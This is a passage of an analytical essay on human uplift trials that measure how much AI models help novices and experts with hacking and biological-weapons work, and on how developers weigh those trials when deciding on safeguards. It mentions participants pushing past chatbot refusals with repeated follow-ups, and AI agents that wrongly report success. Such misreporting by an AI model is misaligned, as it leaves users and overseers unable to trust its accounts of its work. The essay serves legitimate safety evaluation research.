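The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their three-day task was too easy to reveal uplift, because most people could complete it without the model. They recommend making such tasks harder, for example by limiting the time. Hong and colleagues suggest allowing more time, because only one person in 15 finished their eight-week sequence. Both recommendations make sense given these completion rates.

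## Trials of help with hacking

Researchers can test hacking more realistically than biological attacks, because volunteers can break into practice computers without endangering anyone. Even so, they have published fewer human trials on hacking than on biology, and most are small. The hacking trials usually use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a person attacks a practice system or studies a program to find a hidden piece of text.

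### Meta's two one-hour sessions

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial in which Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model. The 62 volunteers were all Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but little or no hacking experience.

Everyone spent an hour attacking one practice computer using a search engine. After a five-to-ten-minute break, they spent an hour attacking another using both a search engine and the model, which had no safeguards. The researchers gave no guidance on how much to use the model. They divided each attack into four phases, from surveying the target to taking full control of it, and checked people's progress against records of what they had typed.

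| | Phases completed with the model | Average time saved per phase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more (39 instead of 32) | 9 minutes 12 seconds | 0.34 |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 minute 44 seconds | 0.75 |

Neither group's result was statistically significant. The 31 novices completed an average of about one of the four phases in each hour, and none completed all four. Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to novices was marginal. But treating each phase as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval from about 20% fewer phases completed with the model to 80% more, so the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit.

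An hour also left little time to learn to use the model. Under the earlier learning formula, the hypothetical beginner would get an average of 31% of the possible help, barely more than the 30% they started with. Waiting for answers also took up time. One reply shown in the paper took 37 seconds to appear, and 30 replies like it would have taken almost 19 minutes of the hour.

### Why the fixed order matters

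Participants always had the model in the second hour, so the trial can't separate the model's help from the benefit of practice. Novices could get used to the tools in the first hour and reuse what they had learned in the second. The researchers randomised which computer people attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the two computers can't explain the result.

Meta's volunteers used the model second, after an hour's practice, so the comparison adds the benefit of practice to the effect of the model and makes the model look more useful than it is. If half the volunteers had used the model first, their results would have understated its effect by the same amount, and averaging the two groups would have given the correct figure. If an hour's practice enabled about one novice in four to complete one more phase, practice alone would account for the novices' seven extra phases.

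The second hour also had disadvantages. Some sessions ran late, which may have put pressure on people with meetings to attend. One volunteer let the model finish its long replies so the researchers would have a complete record. If such delays outweighed the benefit of practice, p would be negative and the trial would underestimate the model's effect.

Practice probably mattered more for the novices, because they had the most to learn, so the fixed order probably exaggerated their uplift. The short session and their inexperience with the model probably reduced it. The data can't show which error was larger.

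Giving half the volunteers the model first would only partly solve the problem. Twenty-two of the 31 novices said they had learned faster with the model. If they had, people who used it first would know more going into the hour without it, and the averaged result would be slightly too low. Putting people in separate model and control groups avoids this but requires more participants.

### A trial with a random order

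In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts each studied two programs to work out how someone could extract a secret from them. The researchers randomised the order of the programs and which one participants could use a model for. Participants had no fixed time limit and spent an average of just over an hour on each program. Two graders scored their written explanations out of eight, and the researchers divided each score by the number of minutes taken.

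Novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute with a model, an increase of 98% before rounding (p = 0.03). That brought them to about the same rate as experts, whose rate did not change significantly with a model. But people who stop early can score higher on this measure. Someone who earns two points in ten minutes has a rate of 0.2, while someone who earns all eight in 100 minutes has a rate of only 0.08. The result is therefore good evidence that models helped novices understand programs faster, but weaker evidence that they helped more novices find a way in.

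People who had often used models for this kind of work did no better with them than people who had used them less. Skill in using models may still matter, because the researchers had looked for participants with some experience of this kind, so few can have been complete beginners. The software also offered the most common requests as menu options, with the prompts already written, and people typed their own questions in only 75 of 1,517 interactions. Like the customer-support assistant, the tool required little skill, so the finding may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

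The ten best performers made an average of 1.7 requests to the model about each part of a program, compared with 3.4 among the ten worst. The best performers also tended to ask when they first looked at a part, rather than coming back to ask again later. They may have been better at judging when a model is useful, but heavy use may also be a sign of difficulty, as in the laboratory trial.

### Eight hours with a chatbot

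AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half had access to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours.

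On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so this trial had a floor effect even though it lasted eight times as long as Meta's session with the model. The uplift estimates for attack completion were generally not statistically significant. If about half the participants were novices, each arm had roughly 39 of them, and an 18-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

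Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures were not significant either. If AI helped some weaker participants finish just before the deadline, their slow times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, people with models were more likely to start each task. But fewer people probably reached the later questions in a chain, which would make any uplift there harder to detect.

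Safeguards also reduced the help people received. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. The trial tested the products as the companies offered them, so its result may underestimate how much the same models could help without safeguards.

A smaller trial found clearer evidence of uplift by measuring partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, either with code from language models or with only the internet. Novices got 0.88 steps further on average with the code (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

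A second analysis, which compared the effects on each task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would get further than a random person without it, with a confidence interval of 46% to 72%. A 50% chance would mean no difference. With only eight tasks, this analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most, closing an average of 47% of the gap with the best performers. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because people who do badly on one attempt often do better on the next even if nothing else changes. Selecting the weakest performers by their results without the code would therefore exaggerate how much the code helped them.

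### Whether fast feedback helps people learn

Hackers usually get feedback within seconds, so they might learn to use a model faster than people doing biological work. This is a conjecture, since none of these trials tested whether faster feedback makes people better at using a model.

The most direct evidence is anecdotal. In June 2023, researchers gave four people, three of whom had never written code, a week of hacking exercises to solve with either ChatGPT or Google. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) quotes one participant who got through the challenges much faster after figuring out how to use ChatGPT. Several others stressed the importance of finding the right question. But the participants were also learning to hack, and the exercises became harder as they went on.

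Fast feedback also has limits, because a failed attempt shows that something is wrong but not which step caused it. Another participant lost more than an hour to a wrong answer from ChatGPT. In one case, the model gave a 30-character string with 25 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss.

Participants in the trial by Basque and colleagues could not run the programs they were studying, so they had no quick way to check the model's claims. Three people with a model reported a security flaw that the model had suggested but that did not exist. They spent more than three times as long as average on the relevant parts of the program. Running the program to test the claim might have saved them time, but the researchers did not compare people who could run the program with people who could not.

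Programmers also get rapid feedback, yet METR found no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with a new coding tool. Hackers may still learn faster than people in a laboratory, but researchers can't assume that a few hours are enough.

### When an agent does the work

A chatbot user has to describe the problem, carry out each suggestion and report what happened. An AI agent can do most of this itself by running commands, reading the results and trying again. This removes many of the steps where an unskilled user could go wrong.

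RAND's researchers tested how much difference this might make by giving the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models from 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

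If a plain request is enough to solve a challenge, a beginner can immediately get nearly all the help the model can give, and months of practice add little. This comparison is the best evidence that agents make user skill less important, but it is indirect because the researchers recruited no new participants. The researchers knew the challenges and could presumably tell when the agent needed help, whereas a novice might give up or believe a false report of success. The models had also improved since the human trial, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better models from the effect of using an agent.

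Results from a hacking contest point the other way. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams with agents completed a significantly higher share of challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the gains were large for experienced teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The organisers did not randomly assign the agents, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in many ways. "Skill" in the contest also includes knowledge of hacking, not just skill with models.

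Both findings could be correct if user skill matters less on tasks that an agent can complete alone and more on tasks at the edge of its ability. These hypothetical success rates illustrate the idea:

| | Beginner with models | Practised user |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate task, chatbot | 20% | 50% |
| Moderate task, agent | 90% | 95% |
| Hard task, agent | 5% | 30% |

On the moderate task, practice adds 30 percentage points with a chatbot but only 5 with an agent. On the hard task, practice adds 25 points with an agent, because the user has to notice when the agent is stuck and redirect it. As models improve, more tasks move into the middle row, but attackers may also attempt harder ones.

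To test directly whether agents make skill at using models less important, a trial would measure this skill in hacking novices, then randomly give some a chatbot and others an agent based on the same model. Agents would have reduced the importance of skill if skilled model users did much better than unskilled ones with the chatbot but not with the agent. The published human evidence is much more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that an agent made it easier for a novice to get started, but it studied only one student.

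Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's security researchers of logs that hackers accidentally exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels were using AI, including coding agents, to develop attacks and look for weaknesses in software. The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and without a comparison group they can't show how much the models improved anyone's chances of success.

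### Why developers rely on automated tests

Some developers still define dangerous cyber capabilities by how much a model helps people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold based on "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, which controlled trials could measure. But developers now rely mostly on automated tests, in which a model attacks practice systems without a human participant.

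These tests are much faster and cheaper. RAND's human trial required up to about 1,250 hours of participants' time, while the agent needed less than an hour per challenge. Human trials can also be out of date by the time they are published. AISI measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time human experts take to do them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between the start of RAND's trial and its publication in May 2026. In the same period, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete every step of a simulated attack, the second model to do so.

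Automated tests have a limit similar to a short time limit, because testers cap how much text a model can process. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* describes a study in which raising the cap from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A test with a low cap can underestimate what a patient attacker could do by paying for more computing.

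A model's score also can't show how many unskilled people would choose a suitable target, keep going after a refusal, or notice that an agent had wrongly reported success. Nor can it show how much an expert could add by directing the agent. Most practice systems have no one defending them, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, who could detect an attack and respond. A user's judgement about when to stop or change course might matter more in such a test than against an undefended computer.

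## How trial results are read in decisions about dangerous capabilities

Developers now rely mostly on automated tests, but a human trial was part of the evidence in one of the best-documented decisions about safeguards.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic requires ASL-3 for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons.

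Anthropic uses rule-out tests to look for evidence that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests to look for evidence that it has crossed one. It describes human trials as typical of rule-in tests, but it used the Opus 4 trial to see whether it could rule danger out. Underestimating uplift does more harm when a trial is used this way, because a small gain among inexperienced users may be falsely reassuring. A large gain would still be a valid warning, since experienced users would probably gain at least as much.

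Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 in the planning trial was within Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8, but too close to it for the company to rule out danger. Anthropic had also judged that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

No score in the trial could have met Anthropic's higher threshold, the one for significant added risk. The control arm averaged 25%, so even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio of the average scores would have been only 4. Anthropic also named a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as significant. If that means the difference between the average scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A high score could still have left Anthropic unable to rule out danger.

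If the trial underestimated the model's benefit even slightly, the true ratio for attackers could be above the lower level of 2.8. With the control arm at 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to an average of 70% in the model arm, a gain of 45 points instead of the 38 that Anthropic measured. Attackers would exceed that ratio if the participants got less than about 84% of the benefit that attackers would get. Anthropic gave participants no guidance on using the tools and at most two days, so a shortfall of that size is plausible. But attackers with more time might also do better without the model. If the control average rose to 30% and the model average to 75%, for example, the ratio would be 2.5.

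Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without ASL-3 protections, partly because its ratio in the trial was 1.70. The gain was 17 points, so the true ratio would exceed 2.8 only if participants missed more than 60% of the available benefit. Inexperience alone is less likely to explain a shortfall that large. But the participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released.

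Evidence about Opus 4 also came from specialists at Deloitte, who tested the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would have the stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start improving them through use. The trial's result therefore did not prompt the decision. The result gave Anthropic no reason to reverse the decision, but that does not show the decision was necessary.

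The same document gives a reason to distrust short trials. Experts had told Anthropic that models would contribute to CBRN risk mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. Anthropic was also uncertain how long a person needs access to a model to get uplift, and said it would keep assessing this.

Precaution was easier to justify because Anthropic could undo it. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, models that check requests and replies and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and to need moderate extra computing. It said it might turn the protections off if it later found the model was below the threshold. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional".

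OpenAI made a similar decision the same year. It lacked "definitive evidence" that its model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm but took a precautionary approach anyway, according to a statement preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

### What developers test in late 2026

Trials of novices now have less influence on whether Anthropic applies safeguards, because it already assumes that its strongest models have passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, now called CB-1. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has passed this threshold, but that it treats these models as if they had. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, the same way. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models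 that do not advance the frontier of capabilities, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment.

Much of the human testing now concerns a higher threshold, CB-2. A model would cross it if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired each of five PhD biologists with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist.

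The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The exercise resembles the skilled-operator design described earlier, but every team had both a model and an expert user, so it can't show how much either contributed.

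Anthropic's science fellows, who tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, found that they needed their knowledge of the subject to ask useful questions. Testers who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. In its account of these tests, Anthropic does not discuss whether more time or more practice with models would have changed the results.

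The exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also lasted 16 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's findings. The two scenarios had 16 participants each, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, or 7.5 times as long as the teams had.

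Graders guessed that ratio rather than measuring it against people who worked without the model, and METR's programmers showed how wrong such guesses can be. The ratio also concerns speed, and someone who could not finish in 16 hours without a model might still finish in a month. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the teams had significant problems with the software around the model, and a patient attacker might solve them. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for not making clear what score would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before release.

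OpenAI's latest tests rely less on ordinary users. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of the High and Critical biological thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusion that both new models meet the High threshold. Turner (2026) discusses a selection of the biological tests in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, and most of these involve the model alone. In one, the model had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work without further instructions.

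In another test, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw sensitive information from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate the early efforts of someone without specialised knowledge, and concluded that the model was weak at coming up with new threats. But using such simple prompts meant the test assumed a user with little skill at using models. The result is therefore informative about a beginner's first attempts, but much less so about someone who has spent months learning what to ask.

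The evidence on Google DeepMind is older and predates its current models. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for the company in July 2025.

Governments also fund and run tests, but outsiders can't always check the methods. AISI paid for RAND's eight-hour hacking trial, whose design is public. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk since 2024, but it gives the company only high-level results, which Anthropic does not publish. Secrecy about weapons is reasonable, but it means readers can't judge whether the testers had enough skill or time.

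### Trials that outlast the release schedule

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how little time outside evaluators have. SecureBio received access to the model on October 26 and an updated version on November 6, and it delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. The eight-week laboratory trial would not have fitted into the 22 days between first access and release, even if participants had already been recruited.

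Luca Righetti, who helped run that trial, discusses this problem in the February 2026 post for METR. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and four frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti proposes keeping quick automated tests for every model and adding detailed human trials, at first about twice a year and later more often. The trials would check whether the automated tests still predict what people can do. If policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appeared.

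A continuous trial of this kind would track improvements in the models, but each new group would start with little practice. To learn how much practice improves results, the researchers would also need to bring back some earlier participants.

Righetti's plan depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards after a worrying result. It can't do so once people have downloaded the model, so an underestimate is more serious for an open-weight model. Waiting for the next trial is also unacceptable if too much harm could happen in the meantime.

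Righetti compares the laboratory trial's $1.9 million cost with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to it. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests that companies could fund the trials jointly or government institutes could run them.

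Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate models' effects in the real world. Slow learning by participants would make the trials underestimate these effects. But the laboratory trial also gave participants models without the usual filters and an already equipped laboratory, which could inflate the measured effect. An attacker without these advantages might get less help from the same model.

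Because safeguards take months to build, Righetti wants companies to develop and test them before a trial shows that they are urgently needed. Using them early would also give companies time to make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions. Anthropic in effect followed this approach with Opus 4.

### Two readings of a low result

On one reading, a low result from inexperienced users can't rule out danger. The trial measures the model and the user together, so a strong model can get the same result as a weak one if its users are inexperienced. People planning an attack have reason to practise, may work for months and can recruit someone who is good with models. A developer that relies on the result is treating the users' limitations as the model's, and those limitations may disappear after release.

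The other reading is that ordinary users are the right model of most attackers. Few people are both malicious and unusually skilled, and many would give up long before becoming skilled. The laboratory trial gave participants training and eight weeks to work, yet those with more experience using models did not benefit more from them when growing cells. If people who believe in hidden uplift respond to every low result by supposing that a more skilled user or a longer trial would reveal it, no result could prove them wrong.

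Those who worry that trials hide uplift can point out that the number of skilled attackers matters less than how many attacks they would complete. Suppose 950 of 1,000 would-be attackers are ordinary users, whose chance of success rises from 1% to 1.2% with a model. The other 50 are skilled users, whose chance rises from 1% to 10%. The model then adds about two successes among the ordinary users and between four and five among the skilled ones, so a trial of ordinary users would miss most of the added danger.

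Those who trust the trials can reply that this depends on the invented 10%. If practised users reached only 3%, they would add one success, and ordinary users would add most of the danger. With this mix of attackers, the practised group adds more danger only if each practised person gains at least 19 times as much as an ordinary one. None of the trials that included both beginners and experienced users has found a gap close to that size, though none has tested highly practised users on a task as hard as a real attack.

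The objection about claims that nobody can refute is partly right, as a calculation with Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a developer starts with a 30% belief that its model gives dangerous uplift. If the model is safe, a trial finds no significant uplift 90% of the time. If it is dangerous, the chance that the trial misses this depends on who takes part:

| View of the trial | Chance of missing a danger | Belief in danger after a low result |
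|---|---|---|
| Practised users, ample time | 10% | 5% |
| Beginners, short time | 50% | 19% |
| The trial can't detect hidden uplift at all | 90% | 30% |

In the last row, the developer would be just as likely to get a low result from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so a low result gives no reason to change the estimate of risk. Someone who always reasons this way makes the claim of hidden uplift impossible to refute. The position in the middle row is more reasonable, and on that view a low result is real but limited evidence of safety. The forecasters who learned the result of the laboratory trial responded in roughly this way, and more of them lowered their estimates of risk than raised them.

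The developer's decision should then depend on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is ten times as bad as putting them on a safe one, the developer should apply them whenever it puts the chance that the model is dangerous above 1 in 11, or about 9%. It would keep the safeguards after a low result from beginners and could remove them after a low result from practised users. A developer can therefore reasonably apply safeguards even when it believes its model is probably safe.

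The first reading is therefore right about what a single low result can justify, at least when a mistake would be catastrophic. But its supporters should say how much they expect more practice or time to increase uplift, so that a later trial could prove them wrong.

### Designs that could settle the disagreement

Experiments can't fully settle the disagreement, because they can show how much practised or patient users gain but not how many attackers will become practised. Estimating that number requires evidence about attackers themselves. Anthropic expects to learn more about how many potential attackers there are, and how long they need access, by consulting experts and monitoring use of its models.

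Randomly assigning time limits, as described earlier, would test whether AI helps people more when they have more time. If short trials hide uplift, the gain from AI should be larger with the longer limit. If the gain stayed the same or the control group caught up, a short trial would be an adequate guide to what a patient attacker could do, at least on that task.

Adding a group of novices who work with an expert model user could be the quickest way to test how much skill in using the model matters, because nobody has to wait for novices to improve. The trial could adapt Anthropic's 16-hour exercise, with untrained people in place of PhD biologists. Other novices would use the model alone, and each group would have a matching control group without a model.

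Suppose novices gained 15 points from the model alone and 40 points with an operator, each compared with the matching control group. A trial of novices using the model alone would then miss more than half of what the model could add, because they lack skill in using it. If the gains were 15 and 18 points, better use of the model would add little on that task, and the case for trusting ordinary trials would be stronger.

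An operator can't show how quickly a novice would reach the same level. To find out, researchers could test the same participants in both arms twice, three months apart, with equally difficult tasks and the same time limit. Between the tests, the model arm would practise with models on harmless problems from other fields while the control arm practised without them. If uplift rose, practice would be the likely reason. The researchers would have to use the same version of the model both times, because otherwise the rise could be due to improvements in the model.

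Comparing people with their own earlier scores also makes the trial much smaller. The time-limit trial described earlier needs 50 people in each of four groups. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.7, a repeated trial needs only about 30% as many per group, or 15, to detect the same difference. It also needs only two groups, because the same people provide both sets of scores, so the total falls from 200 to 30. Researchers should recruit more than 30, since some people will drop out over three months, and those who see the least benefit may leave first.

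Reporting results by participants' experience level would cost the least, because researchers could do it in any trial they already plan to run. A short practical test would measure skill more reliably than participants' own reports. Researchers could also recruit equal numbers of skilled and unskilled users. If only a fifth of volunteers are skilled, this would make the comparison between the two groups as precise as recruiting 56% more people without balancing the groups.

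None of these trials would fit into the three weeks before a release, but they could run on Righetti's twice-yearly schedule. Righetti also recommends recording predictions beforehand, which would help by committing each side to a position before the trial. A developer that hoped to remove safeguards could publish, before the first session, the largest gain it would accept among novices working with skilled operators.
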